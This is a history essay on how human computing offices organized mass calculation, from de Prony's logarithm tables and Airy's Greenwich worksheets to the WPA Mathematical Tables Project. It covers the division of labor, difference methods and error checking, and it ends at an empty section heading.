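# Human Computing Offices and the Mathematical Tables Project: How Mass Calculation Was Organized

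## What human computing offices were and why science needed them

A human computing office was a group of people paid to do long calculations by hand, following instructions written by a planner, who was usually a mathematician or scientist. The workers were called computers, a word that meant a person from the early seventeenth century until the middle of the twentieth, when it came to mean an electronic machine. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing still described the human computer as someone who follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. Observatories, navies, armies, telephone companies and aircraft laboratories all had such offices. The largest, the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, employed about 450 people at its peak.

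### What a table was for

Many of these offices produced mathematical tables, which are printed lists of a function's values at regular steps, such as the sine of every minute of arc or the logarithm of every whole number up to 100,000. Once one group had calculated the values, thousands of readers could look them up instead of repeating the work.

Logarithms show how much labor this saved. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30103 and the logarithm of 3 is 0.47712. Their sum is 0.77815, which is listed in the table beside 6, the product of 2 and 3. For two seven-digit numbers, the same procedure replaces a long multiplication with one addition and three look-ups. John Napier published the idea in 1614, Henry Briggs printed the logarithms of the first thousand numbers to fourteen decimal places in 1617, and people used such books until cheap scientific calculators arrived in the 1970s.

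Astronomers also needed a second kind of table, which listed where the sun, moon and planets would be on each date, so they could compare these positions with what they saw through the telescope. Gunners needed firing tables to look up how high to point the barrel of a heavy gun for a given distance, temperature, air density and wind. Nobody could work this out in the field, because calculating a single trajectory by hand took 30 to 40 hours, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women*.

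Navigators had the most to lose from an error in a printed table. A ship's officer measured the sun's height at noon, looked up its declination for that date (its angular distance north or south of the celestial equator), and found the ship's latitude by adding and subtracting. Each minute of arc by which the table was wrong shifted the ship's calculated position by one nautical mile. Nathaniel Bowditch, who compiled an American navigation manual at the start of the nineteenth century, complained in a preface quoted by Ocean Navigator that his predecessor Moore had treated 1800 as a leap year, which it was not. Near the equinoxes the declination changes by 23 or 24 minutes a day, so the one-day mistake made some of Moore's entries 23 miles wrong. Bowditch blamed the mistake for the loss of two vessels. That claim calls for some caution because he was selling a competing book, but the size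 of the error follows from the astronomy. Because Moore's rule was wrong, a second computer who followed it perfectly would have produced the same wrong numbers.

Other errors began with a single misprinted digit. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, a letter to the *Assurance Magazine*, the table-maker Sang answered a reader in Milwaukee who had found a wrong last digit in the logarithm of 52943. Sang traced the error to a ten-place table that Adriaan Vlacq had published in 1628, where the last five digits read 85868 instead of 85468. Anyone who shortened Vlacq's figure to seven places therefore rounded up instead of down. Sang found the same wrong digit in tables of 1741, 1792, 1795, 1804, 1838, 1841 and 1844.

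The error was tiny. The wrong seven-place entry differs from the true logarithm by 0.53 of a unit in the last place, and the right entry differs by 0.47. But the error lasted for more than two centuries because table-makers copied one another, and a careful reader who compared their tables would have found that they agreed and taken that as proof that the entry was right.

### Differences

Table-makers had a method that spared them most of the multiplication, and it runs through the whole history of the computing offices. Take a list of values and subtract each entry from the next. The results are the first differences. Subtract those from one another in the same way and the results are the second differences, and so on. For the squares of the first five whole numbers:

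| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The second differences are always 2, so a computer can run the process backwards. The computer adds 2 to the latest first difference, 9, to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36, the square of 6. Repeating the steps gives 11 + 2 = 13 and 36 + 13 = 49, the square of 7. Someone who doesn't know what squaring is can extend the table this way indefinitely.

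The same method works for any polynomial. If the highest power is three, the third differences are constant; if it is four, the fourth differences are constant, and so on. Sines and logarithms are not polynomials, but a polynomial can match them very closely over a short enough interval. A planner could therefore calculate a few exact values by harder methods and leave computers to fill the gaps by addition. The exact values had to be frequent enough to keep the small difference between the polynomial and the true function from growing.

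Work this simple seemed suited to a machine. In the 1820s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do exactly these additions on columns of numbered wheels. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) connects the design to his wish to rid logarithmic and trigonometrical tables of error for the sake of astronomy and navigation. Babbage never completed a full version. Sang lists Babbage's own 1841 logarithm table among the books with Vlacq's misprint.

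### From three people to several hundred

Histories of organized computing usually open with Halley's comet. Edmond Halley had concluded that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and in 1705 he forecast its return for 1758. He later widened the window to late 1758 or early 1759, according to Wakefield (2005) in *Halley's Quest*. He could not be more precise because the time between returns varies. Jupiter and Saturn pull on the comet by amounts that depend on where each planet is, and Halley found no formula for the combined effect. A more precise forecast required someone to calculate the pulls step by step around the comet's orbit and add them up.

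The French astronomer Jérôme Lalande took this on in June 1757. He asked the mathematician Alexis Clairaut for a method and received a program of work. Lalande brought in Nicole-Reine Lepaute for the arithmetic. She had already calculated a table of pendulum swings for her husband's book on clocks. According to MacTutor's *Nicole-Reine Etable de Labrière Lepaute*, an entry in an online archive of the history of mathematics, Lalande recalled that for six months "we calculated from morning to night, sometimes even at meals". They had to find each planet's distance from the comet for every degree of the comet's path over 150 years. If that means two full circuits of the sun, they had to find roughly 1,400 distances and then calculate a force from each.

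In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet would take about 618 days longer to complete its current orbit than its previous one, and that it would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759. The Paris Observatory's *Nicole-Reine Lepaute (1723-1788)* attributes 518 of those days to Jupiter and 100 to Saturn. Charles Messier, who had spent two years looking for the comet from Paris, gives its closest approach as March 13, about a month before the forecast. In *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet*, Messier quotes Clairaut's warning that the small quantities he had left out could shift the date by a month. So Clairaut expected any error to come from his approximations, and he did not mention arithmetic mistakes.

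The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert called the achievement "more laborious than deep". In *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, the historian of computing Grier (2001) reports this remark and adds that few people shared d'Alembert's doubts for long and that others soon organized groups of their own.

Governments became the steadiest users of mass calculation because an almanac of the sun, moon and planets goes out of date every year, and a seafaring state needs a permanent staff to calculate the next one. Lalande edited the French almanac from 1760 to 1776, and Lepaute helped him compute its tables. In Britain, the *Nautical Almanac* began in the 1760s under Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, whose computers worked at home. By the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony was running a workshop in France that divided the work into much smaller tasks. The United States Navy's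 almanac office, founded in the mid-nineteenth century, followed the older pattern and mailed detailed instructions to skilled mathematicians. One of them, Maria Mitchell, later became the first professor of astronomy at Vassar College.

Observatories brought the computers into one room. When George Airy took over the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1835, he inherited a backlog of observations that nobody had turned into usable positions. He gave the work to boys between 13 and 20, who worked under two assistants on a strict timetable. They filled in printed worksheets that showed which operation to do on which numbers and where to write each result. Airy's combination of a manager, worksheets and standard methods of checking remained the usual pattern for most of a century. In the 1870s the American almanac, the Naval Observatory and the Harvard Observatory also set up central offices,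 which Grier compares to the business offices of the period. In the same decade the US Army Signal Corps applied the idea to weather data, where a late answer was worthless. Its computers worked in intense two-hour shifts.

During the First World War, both sides needed people to compute map grids, navigation tables and, above all, artillery tables. Grier counts about sixty computers at the US Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland, who gathered and processed ballistics data, and another ten in Washington who produced range tables. After the war, the Department of Agriculture set up a bureau to process farm data, Bell Telephone hired eleven women to calculate for its scientists, and a cooperative at Indiana University prepared tables of functions. The aeronautical laboratory at Langley in Virginia started its first women's computing pool, a central group that took in work from many departments,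 in 1935. The Mathematical Tables Project began in New York in 1938.

According to Shell-Gellasch's (2006) review of Grier's *When Computers Were Human*, computing groups grew from three people in the 1750s to tens in the nineteenth century and more than one or two hundred in the first half of the twentieth. Electronic machines replaced the large offices within about twenty years of the Second World War, though teams of human computers worked into the 1980s, according to Smithsonian magazine.

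### Who did the computing

Scientists needed tables but could rarely pay for them. Peter Barlow, a British computer who published a volume of his own calculations in the early nineteenth century, complained that the time, the printing costs and the small number of buyers ruled out any adequate return. To survive, computing offices had to hire people who would calculate accurately for modest pay, and they found them largely among those excluded from better-paid professions.

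At Greenwich the computers were boys. Airy believed that only a man of respectable social rank could direct an observatory and keep his authority over the staff, so a boy computer could rise only so far, whatever his talent. In the United States, most computing offices hired women only after ordinary businesses had begun to employ them as clerks, stenographers and bookkeepers. Computing suited employers' ideas of proper work for women. At Harvard, according to Smithsonian magazine, it was done indoors during the day, while the men observed at night. By the early 1900s computing had joined teaching and nursing as one of the few careers open to women with college degrees. Two world wars then took men away from the work while greatly increasing the demand for calculation.

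Some of these women were badly underused, and most women with the title of computer never rose above it. Elizabeth Webb Wilson, the first woman the army hired as a computer in 1918, had won the mathematics prize at George Washington University. Sallie Pero, who had won the equivalent prize at Barnard College and taken a master's degree at Columbia, was an exception. She joined the telephone company AT&T as a computer in 1915, became an engineer there four years later and eventually held six patents. Dorothy Vaughan, a high school mathematics teacher, more than doubled her salary when she went to Langley during the Second World War. Virginia's segregation laws put her and her Black colleagues there in a separate office from the white computers.

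According to Grier, the most able computers were nearly the equals of the scientists they served, but their class, education, gender or ethnicity kept them out of scientific careers. He says others knew little more than basic arithmetic. De Prony's workers and most of those in New York were in this second group. Shell-Gellasch writes that the staff of the large offices were mostly high school graduates who needed work, and that they spent long hours on parts of a project they knew little or nothing about.

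This mixture makes the record hard to interpret. When an office staffed by prize-winning mathematicians produced an accurate table, the credit may belong to the system of worksheets and checks, or to overqualified people who noticed when a number looked wrong. An office full of beginners is a better test of the system, because a worker who does not know what a Bessel function is cannot tell that its value is absurd. The planners could not make up for that by redoing the work themselves, since they needed the office because they lacked the time to do the calculations.

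People who plan to run many AI instances on research (an instance is one running copy of an AI model, working on its own task) now ask what let a few planners in the computing offices get reliable results from many workers, and where that stopped working. They too expect a few people to direct and check far more work than those people could do themselves. The computing offices faced that problem for nearly two hundred years. One large difference is that their planners could usually write down every step in advance, which a researcher often cannot do.

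## Splitting a calculation into steps anyone could do

Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, made the most ambitious early attempt to write down every step of a large calculation in advance. In October 1791 he became director of the Bureau du Cadastre, a new office set up to survey the country's land so that the state could tax it fairly. The government was also introducing decimal units and divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so surveyors whose instruments followed the new division needed new tables of sines and tangents. Late in 1793 Lazare Carnot, one of the men directing the war effort, ordered tables more accurate than any before them. Roegel (2011) reconstructs the work from the manuscripts and the office's pay records in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*.

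De Prony later said that he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* by chance in an antiquarian bookshop, at the chapter on pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms the way a factory makes pins. Parts of the story are doubtful. Roegel points out that de Prony did not mention Smith in his notice of 1801. De Prony also claimed that his classes at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea, but the school did not yet exist. The comparison with pin-making is also loose. Each of Smith's pin-makers specialized in a different operation, while about twenty of de Prony's workers all did the same additions on different stretches of the tables.

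### Three sections

De Prony grouped his staff by how much mathematics they knew. Babbage, who admired the project, described the groups in an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy. Five or six mathematicians, among them Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight calculators, who were used to both algebra and arithmetic, used the formulas to work out an exact starting value and its first, second and higher differences for each stretch of table. They sent these to the third group, the computers, who completed the table by adding and subtracting. The calculators then compared each result with one that other computers had produced separately.

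Nearly all the mathematics went into the starting values. For the logarithms, the calculators began with a table of the whole numbers up to 10,000, to 19 decimal places. If a number had factors, they added the logarithms of the factors: log 104 is three times log 2 plus log 13. For a prime number x they used its two neighbors and a short correction:

log x = ½ log(x + 1) + ½ log(x − 1) + M [ 1/(2x² − 1) + ⅓ (1/(2x² − 1))³ + … ], where M = 0.43429…

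For example, log 102 is 2.008600 and log 104 is 2.017033. The value halfway between them is 2.012817, and adding the correction of 0.000020 gives 2.012837, which is log 103 to six places.

This small table supplied the starting values for the large one, which ran from 10,000 to 200,000. For example, 10,400 is 100 times 104, so its logarithm is 2 plus log 104. The calculators could copy out the logarithm of every 200th number this way with almost no work. They still had to use further formulas to find six differences at each of these 950 points. The first difference at n, for instance, is M (1/n − 1/2n² + 1/3n³ − …).

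### Building a table by addition

The computers extended a table as in the earlier example of the squares. Cubes need one more column of differences. Suppose a calculator hands over only the top row of this table, which gives the cube of 10 and its three differences:

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 331 | 66 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,331 | 397 | 72 | 6 |
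| 12 | 1,728 | 469 | 78 | 6 |
| 13 | 2,197 | 547 | 84 | 6 |
| 14 | 2,744 | 631 | 90 | 6 |
| 15 | 3,375 | | | |

To fill any empty place, the computer adds the number directly above it and the number to the right of that one. Three additions complete a row: 1,000 + 331 = 1,331, 331 + 66 = 397, and 66 + 6 = 72. Logarithms work the same way with more columns. Some of their differences are negative, because logarithms rise more and more slowly, and in those columns the computer subtracts.

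The method's weakness is that a small error in the top row grows on the way down. If the calculator writes 67 instead of 66 for the second difference, the five new cubes come out as 1,331, 1,729, 2,200, 2,750 and 3,385, which are too large by 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. A one-unit error in the second difference grows to p(p − 1)/2 units after p rows, or 19,900 units after 200 rows. After 200 rows, a one-unit error in the first difference grows to 200 units, one in the third to 1,313,400 and one in the fourth to nearly 65 million.

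The calculators could not avoid such errors, because the differences of a logarithm have endless decimals and they had to round them. They kept the errors small by writing the differences with extra decimals: 14 places for the logarithm itself, 16 for the first difference, 18 for the second and so on up to 25 for the sixth. Roegel calculates the worst case, in which every column starts one unit wrong and all the errors are in the same direction. After 200 rows they add up to about one unit in the thirteenth decimal place, not counting any rounding by the computers. With the same number of decimals, the worst-case error after 400 rows would be about seventeen times as large. So each run stopped after 200 numbers, and the next began from a fresh exact value.

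Babbage attributed the choice of interval to the labor it saved the computers, and he thought a machine could use an interval three or four times as long. The two explanations are compatible, because a longer run needs fewer starting values from the calculators but more decimals in the differences, which the computers have to carry through every addition.

Even in these simple steps, someone had to decide how to round a difference before adding it to the next column, because the columns had different numbers of decimals. Roegel concludes that de Prony left a great deal of the scheme unspecified, and that he and his colleagues probably noticed too late.

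### Who the computers were

In 1801 de Prony put the number of computers at 60 to 80, but in 1832 he put it at 150 to 200. Roegel thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. A staff list from late 1795 shows 18 computers and checkers, and the astronomer Lalande counted 15 that year. Every name written in the tables also appears in the pay records, which makes a large unlisted workforce unlikely.

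Louis Saget, one of the computers, claimed to produce 200 logarithms a day, which meant roughly 1,000 additions and subtractions. Roegel assumes that each computer averaged 100 correct values a day. At that rate, calculating 400,000 values twice would take one person 8,000 working days, or 16 people 500 days.

Peaucelle also used the pay records in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012). He counted eight mathematicians and fifteen computers during the first calculation, but 45 people during a later round of recalculating and checking. That is more than Roegel allows, though the 45 included checkers and staff borrowed from other work. The bureau's entire staff, including draftsmen, peaked at 75.

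Charles Dupin, a friend of de Prony, said in an 1824 lecture that some of the computers were former hairdressers who had lost their work to a change in fashion. His lecture is the source of the popular story that the computers were unemployed hairdressers whose aristocratic customers had disappeared with the Revolution. De Prony seems never to have mentioned hairdressers, though a few months before the lecture he said that several computers had found in the workshop a refuge that political circumstances made necessary. Roegel accepts Dupin's word but thinks there may have been only two or three hairdressers, and he blames later historians for turning them into the whole workforce.

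The records show a more ordinary office, where a father and son named Saget both worked. When de Prony asked the army not to take some of his computers, the four whose ages he gave were in their twenties. Many of the computers knew considerably more than the addition and subtraction the method required. At least sixteen of the people who recalculated the tables were geographers who had won their places in a national competition to survey Paris. De Prony moved them to the tables because, he said, he had no surveying instruments for them.

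### What the division saved and what it cost

Babbage turned de Prony's arrangement into a general principle in his 1832 book on manufacturing. An employer who gives a whole job to one person must hire someone capable of the hardest step and pay that person's wage even during the easy ones. Dividing the job lets the employer pay for only the skill each step needs. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) quotes Babbage's example of needle-making. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence. Babbage says it is just as wasteful to have an accomplished mathematician do the simplest arithmetic.

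In Babbage's example, the skilled man earns sixteen to twenty times as much as the wheel-turner. The gap in de Prony's office was much smaller. The staff list of autumn 1794 puts Charles Haros, who worked on the formulas, in the same pay class as five men whom Roegel places among the computers. That class earned 3,200 to 4,000 livres a year, so the mathematicians in it earned at most a quarter more than the people who added. Some computers earned less. In 1795 Saget complained that he received 2,600 francs while the others received 3,400, and de Prony raised him to 3,000.

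So de Prony saved the time of people who were hard to find, though he saved little on wages. Calculators produced only one entry in 200 in the large table of logarithms, and computers produced the rest.

Preparing and checking the work used up part of this saving. Peaucelle counts one mathematician for every two computers during the first calculation. He says the mathematicians worked on the starting values into the spring of 1794. The computers then finished a first version in about nine months, by March 1795. He argues that it contained so many errors that de Prony had everything calculated again, and that twice as many people worked on the recalculation and checking, which lasted until February 1798.

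Roegel dates the end of the main work to the middle of 1796 instead. The two also disagree about whether de Prony had planned the duplicate computation from the start, as he later claimed. Lalande's 1795 description supports de Prony, since the computers in it were already doing everything twice, unless Lalande was only repeating what de Prony had told him.

The finished tables filled 17 large volumes, in two manuscript copies, and nobody ever printed them in full. The printer Firmin Didot agreed in 1794 to produce 1,000 pages and had set 527 of them in type by the end of 1795. The government had paid him most of the agreed sum, but in paper money that had lost so much value that he had received only about a third of the sum in gold terms, and he stopped work.

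Peaucelle believes that inflation was partly an excuse. De Prony had roughly doubled the length of the book by insisting on printing the differences as well, and during 1795 he had learned how many calculation errors the manuscript contained. We can only guess what either man was thinking, but Roegel also finds a version of the plan that ran to about 2,000 pages.

Britain considered sharing the cost of printing the tables from 1819 but withdrew in 1824, probably because of the expense and because British users did not want the decimal division of the angle. A French army office published an excerpt in 1891, cut to eight decimals. Other table-makers used the manuscripts to check their own work. But Sang, who had traced Vlacq's misprint through two centuries of tables, complained that the unpublished volumes "barred the way", because nobody would repeat a calculation that seemed to be finished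 already. De Prony had found a fast way to do the additions, but then had difficulty checking and printing the results and finding readers for them.

In his letter to Davy, Babbage estimated that his Difference Engine would reduce the staff needed for tables like de Prony's from 96 to 12. He relied on de Prony's figure for the number of human computers. With Roegel's figure, the whole staff was between 32 and 39, so the engine would have replaced about two-thirds of them instead of seven-eighths.

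Daston thinks the most important people were the seven or eight calculators, because they broke a difficult formula into steps that others could follow. She calls their skill "analytical intelligence" and follows it into the 1930s, when the British *Nautical Almanac* office was bringing in calculating machines. The office had once given the calculation of the moon's transits (its daily crossings of the meridian) to one experienced man, who returned pages ready for the printer four or five months later. After the change, six or seven people shared the work and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The superintendent, Leslie Comrie, told the Admiralty that preparation now made up 20 to 30 percent of the work. According to Daston, the new methods were still at least 20 percent cheaper. Babbage's principle held here only because the cheaper labor saved more than the extra planning cost.

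Daston also questions the idea that simple steps need little thought, arguing that routine calculation was exhausting because it demanded constant attention. De Prony had claimed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the computers with the most limited intelligence, and Babbage repeated this as evidence that a machine could replace them. The manuscripts support Daston's view. They are full of overwritten digits and pasted-in corrections, and Peaucelle finds that many of the errors were single wrong digits, usually from a mistake in carrying. People who understand addition make that kind of mistake when their attention slips.

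### Printed forms at Greenwich

George Airy's printed worksheets at the Royal Observatory also fixed the steps in advance. De Prony's computers had repeated the same few additions down 200 rows, but a person using one of Airy's forms worked through an entire astronomical calculation, in which one step could be quite unlike the next.

Daston describes Edwin Dunkin's first day at Greenwich in August 1838, when he was seventeen. He sat down at eight in the morning in front of a large book of printed forms for calculating where Mercury should appear in the sky, using tables by the astronomer Lindenau. The computer in charge gave him very little instruction. Dunkin made his first entries with a trembling hand, then studied the worked examples in the tables and gained confidence. By eight in the evening the older computers were complimenting him on his progress.

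In the eighteenth century, before Airy, Maskelyne sent printed forms to his computers, who worked at home. The forms divided each calculation into steps and showed when to look up a value and in which of fourteen books of tables. Airy used the same method in a supervised office, where a beginner could ask the person at the next desk for help.

A form could also be reused without new planning. De Prony's calculators had to work out new differences for every stretch of 200 numbers. Once Airy had settled the order of steps for finding a planet's position, the office could use the same form for every date it needed.

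Airy needed more from his computers than de Prony did. They had to use several tables, keep a long calculation in order, and take turns observing at night. Daston therefore hesitates to call Greenwich a factory. Many of the boys soon left, but Dunkin stayed and eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

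## How the Mathematical Tables Project put relief workers to work

The Mathematical Tables Project in New York hired people on unemployment relief, many of whom knew only basic arithmetic. Most had no training in negative numbers. Airy's boys, however, learned to carry an astronomical calculation from start to finish, and many of de Prony's computers knew more mathematics than their additions required. Grier (1998), in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, contrasts the Project's workers with the staff of earlier offices, who were mostly well-educated assistants able to work independently.

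### A relief agency looking for indoor work

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Works Progress Administration (WPA), later renamed the Work Projects Administration, to give jobs to people the Depression had put out of work. It was best known for building roads, schools and sewers, but its managers in New York also wanted a large indoor project. According to Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, they learned that the government had run a computing laboratory for ballistics during the First World War, and they thought a more general one could serve scientists and engineers.

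The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, agreed to sponsor the project. But the WPA could not find an established mathematician to lead it, because WPA jobs went to people who could get no other work and no successful mathematician wanted to risk their reputation by taking one. After a long search, the organizers chose Arnold Lowan, a Romanian immigrant who taught mathematics and physics at Brooklyn College. He had trained as a chemical engineer in Bucharest and earned a doctorate at Columbia University in 1934 (Roegel, 2017, *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*).

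Lowan found the project's mathematical head, Gertrude Blanch, in his evening class on relativity. She handed in much better work than the other students and turned out to have a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell. Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* describes how she got there. Blanch's father died in 1914, the year she finished high school, and for the next fourteen years she supported herself and her mother with clerical jobs. She rose to office manager for a hat-maker. When she told him she was quitting to attend college full-time, he offered to pay her night-school tuition if she stayed, and she finished her first degree at New York University while working full-time. After her doctorate, she found one temporary teaching post at a women's college, then went back to keeping books for a hat store. Rankin blames universities' reluctance to hire women or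 Jews.

Blanch joined in February 1938, a month after the project began. She knew enough mathematics to break a formula into steps, and she had run an office full of clerks. If an established professor had accepted the job, they would probably have lacked that office experience.

### Wages before machines

The WPA paid the computers' wages. The Bureau of Standards supported Lowan, Blanch and a small group of mathematicians, and provided money for rooms and equipment. Most of the computers worked with pencil and paper, although desk calculators were already common. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history from the American codebreaking agency, attributes this to the WPA's aim of employing as many people as possible.

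The astronomer Wallace Eckert, who wrote an early book on scientific calculation with punched-card machines, discussed the project in a letter to IBM in January 1941. In the letter, quoted by Columbia University, he said that anyone planning a large set of tables had to consider "whether the idea is to avoid work or to make it". He did not recommend IBM's machines as a cure for unemployment because they were poorly suited to making work.

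The project had a few second-hand adding machines, most in need of repair. NIST's *Prehistory*, an account by the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the project's leaders kept the machines for themselves. The leaders used them to calculate the starting values for a table and to verify results. De Prony had not let his computers calculate the starting values either.

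At its peak the project had about 450 computers and, by Grier's count, 12 mathematicians, or roughly 37 computers per mathematician. The WPA ran a similar office in Philadelphia, where about 250 white-collar relief workers prepared navigation tables for the Navy. Time's *Azimuth Project* counts eight supervisors there who were not on relief, six of them mathematicians, or about 31 workers per supervisor. New York's small trained staff was therefore not unusual for a relief project.

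Sources differ on when the project's staff peaked. NIST says it had reached 450 by 1940, while the computing magazine Communications of the ACM puts the peak in the Second World War, when the computers were producing tables for the war effort. The project shrank when WPA money ended in early 1943, so the peak must have come before then.

According to Rankin, the WPA originally planned to employ out-of-work mathematicians. IEEE Computer Society's *Ida Rhodes (Hadassah Itzkowitz)*, a biography of one of the project's mathematicians, still describes the project that way. But very few of the recruits had studied any mathematics. Communications of the ACM describes them as unemployed clerks and bookkeepers, and NIST calls them largely unskilled. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a clerk might add columns of figures quickly without knowing how to handle a minus sign.

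### A worksheet crosses the floor

The computers worked in an industrial loft on the West Side of Manhattan. A planning committee under Blanch turned each function into worksheets for them to fill in. Blanch grouped people by the operation they performed. Most only added. A smaller group subtracted, a still smaller one multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two people in the project did division. Blanch watched how people managed with addition before giving the more capable ones subtraction or multiplication.

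Negative numbers were the main difficulty because they come up constantly in this kind of work. To add 5 and −8, a person has to know to subtract 5 from 8 and make the answer negative. Blanch decided not to teach these rules. Computers wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red, and she hung up large signs that told the adders what to do. According to NIST, two black numbers gave a black answer and two red numbers gave a red one. If the colors were mixed, the adder had to pass the sheets to Group 2, the subtraction group.

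In an invented example of how a sheet could move between the groups, the planners need the value of 4a − 3b − c, where a is 217, b is 346 and c is 55. The worksheet has spaces for each product, already marked black or red, and the computers never see the formula.

| Group | Numbers on the sheet | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 217 × 4 | Writes 868 in black |
| Multiplication | 346 × 3 | Writes 1,038 in red |
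| Addition | 868 black, 1,038 red | Hands the sheet to Group 2 |
| Subtraction (Group 2) | 868 black, 1,038 red | Subtracts the smaller from the larger and writes 170 in red |
| Addition | 170 red, 55 red | Writes 225 in red |

A planner would read the final entry as −225. Only the computer in Group 2 had to decide which color the answer should be, and that required just one more rule, which was to use the color of the larger number.

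Computers who multiplied only by single digits could still help with larger multiplications, because a planner could break almost any multiplication into single-digit products and additions by adding lines to the worksheet. To multiply 217 by 43, one computer could write 217 × 3 = 651 and 217 × 4 = 868, then move the second result one place to the left to make 8,680. An adder would then find the total, 9,331. Using differences further reduced the need for multiplication.

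Bookkeepers had long written losses in red ink, and Blanch had kept a company's accounts, so she may have borrowed the idea from that job. The colors let computers work without understanding signs, but a computer who picked up the wrong pencil would change a number's sign without breaking any rule, and every later computer would correctly follow the rules for the wrong sign. A separate group therefore checked the finished sheets.

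Workers also had to stop at every mixed pair of colors, hand the sheet to someone in another group and wait. One competent person with a desk calculator could have done the whole calculation without interruption. The handling time would have been a serious objection to the method at a private firm, but the WPA already had the workers and was trying to create jobs.

When the project later took on classified wartime calculations, Blanch removed anything that might let the staff guess the problem, including physical descriptions, units and the assumptions behind the analysis. Some of the work was for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, though the staff did not know it. They could do these calculations the same way they had calculated sines, because they had never relied on knowing what a number stood for.

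### Rhodes and the care of the workers

Ida Rhodes joined the mathematicians in 1940. She had studied mathematics at Cornell in the mornings and worked twelve-hour nursing shifts at the city hospital starting at one in the afternoon, according to MacTutor's *Ida Rhodes*. She had since taught high school and worked in a department store, in her father's sportswear business and as a clerk in the state labor department. The project hired her to help with the mathematics and check the work done on the floor, and later found that it also needed a nurse.

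Some of the computers had polio, tuberculosis, epilepsy or physical disabilities. Many others had been unable to support their families for years. In an interview that Rankin quotes, Rhodes recalled that looking after them took up "a great percentage of my time". She and Blanch began their own work in the evening, after everybody had left and the telephone had stopped ringing. According to MacTutor, the work Rhodes had to leave until then included checking the tables for consistency.

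Henry Tropp recorded the interview on March 21, 1973 (Library of Congress, 2022). Rhodes was 72 and describing events of thirty years earlier, and she gave no figures for the number of sick workers or the hours their care took. Still, her account suggests that the 450 computers had less mathematical help during the day than the figure of 12 mathematicians implies. If one of the twelve spent most of the day nursing, the project lost close to a twelfth of its planning and checking capacity. Blanch and Rhodes made up the time by staying late.

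Rhodes regarded the care as part of the project's real business. She complained that people who praised the project, Albert Einstein among them, thought only of the tables. She was prouder that workers who had despised themselves had become a team with, in her words, "a magnificent esprit de corps". The WPA existed to put people like them back to work, so rebuilding their morale was part of what the government was paying for. It also helped the tables, since a computer with a regular job, somebody to turn to when ill and some pride in the result was probably more careful than one who expected to be laughed at for being on relief.

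### What the project produced

The main tables in one of the earliest volumes, the *Tables of the Exponential Function* of 1939, list more than 50,000 values over 535 pages. The exponential function, eˣ, describes steady growth and decay, and scientists use it constantly. Between −2.5 and 1, x increases in steps of 0.0001, and the computers had to supply 18 decimal places for each entry in that range. The government sold the book for two dollars in 1945.

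Other volumes covered sines and cosines, natural logarithms, probability functions and the Bessel functions, which appear in problems about waves and heat. Some were for particular trades, giving engineers the stiffness of standard steel angles and channels, and physicists the energy that a hot body radiates at each wavelength. The project chose its functions after discussions with mathematicians, physicists and engineers in the United States and abroad, according to the National Bureau of Standards (1945). The first volume listed the first ten powers of the whole numbers up to 1,000. A more extensive British table appeared only a year later, and the Bureau's own catalogue notes that it replaced the project's volume.

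Grier counts 28 volumes, and NIST counts 37. Grier's figure is easy to verify because Roegel reproduces his list of the main tables. The list adds up to 28 volumes, dated from 1939 to 1949. NIST does not list the volumes it counted.

NIST's total of 37 and NSA's total of 28 probably reflect different ideas of what counts as a volume. The National Bureau of Standards' *Mathematical Tables* (1947) numbers every publication in its main series, beginning with MT1. MT1 to MT17 are books, and the project produced all of them except MT15, which the Bureau's Chester Snow wrote separately. The project's sixteen books are the ones dated 1939 to 1942 in Grier's list. From MT18 onward, the numbers belong to reprints of journal articles, some only two pages long. The Bureau also lists tables for the War Department and mentions many shorter ones that it had not yet catalogued. NIST's total could include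 some of these, but there is no proof that NIST arrived at it this way. NSA says Columbia University Press published all 28 of the volumes it counts, which cannot be right, because the government itself sold the sixteen books from the main series.

All the sources agree that work began in January 1938, but the end date depends on what counts as the end. The WPA stopped running the project in March 1943, and the Bureau of Standards took it over with support from the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. The staff moved to smaller quarters and worked mainly for the military, preparing ballistics tables, tables for the LORAN radio navigation system and plans for clearing minefields with bombs. The Bureau renamed the project the Computation Laboratory in July 1947. In 1948 some of its members moved to Washington, while Blanch went to Los Angeles to lead another computing office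 and Lowan went to Yeshiva University. The end date can therefore be 1947, for the end of the name, or 1948, for the end of the New York office. NIST gives 1947 in one place and 1946 in another, but 1946 is harder to explain because the Navy was still paying for the work after the war.

Roegel points out that the project's purpose was less to finish quickly than to keep the computers busy with useful work. If Lowan had bought 100 desk calculators and finished each table in half the time, he would have had to find twice as many tables or send people home. Volumes per worker therefore reflect the WPA's rules more than how well Blanch organized the floor. Accuracy is a fairer test, because a table full of mistakes would have been useless however many people it had employed.

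### The scientists' objection

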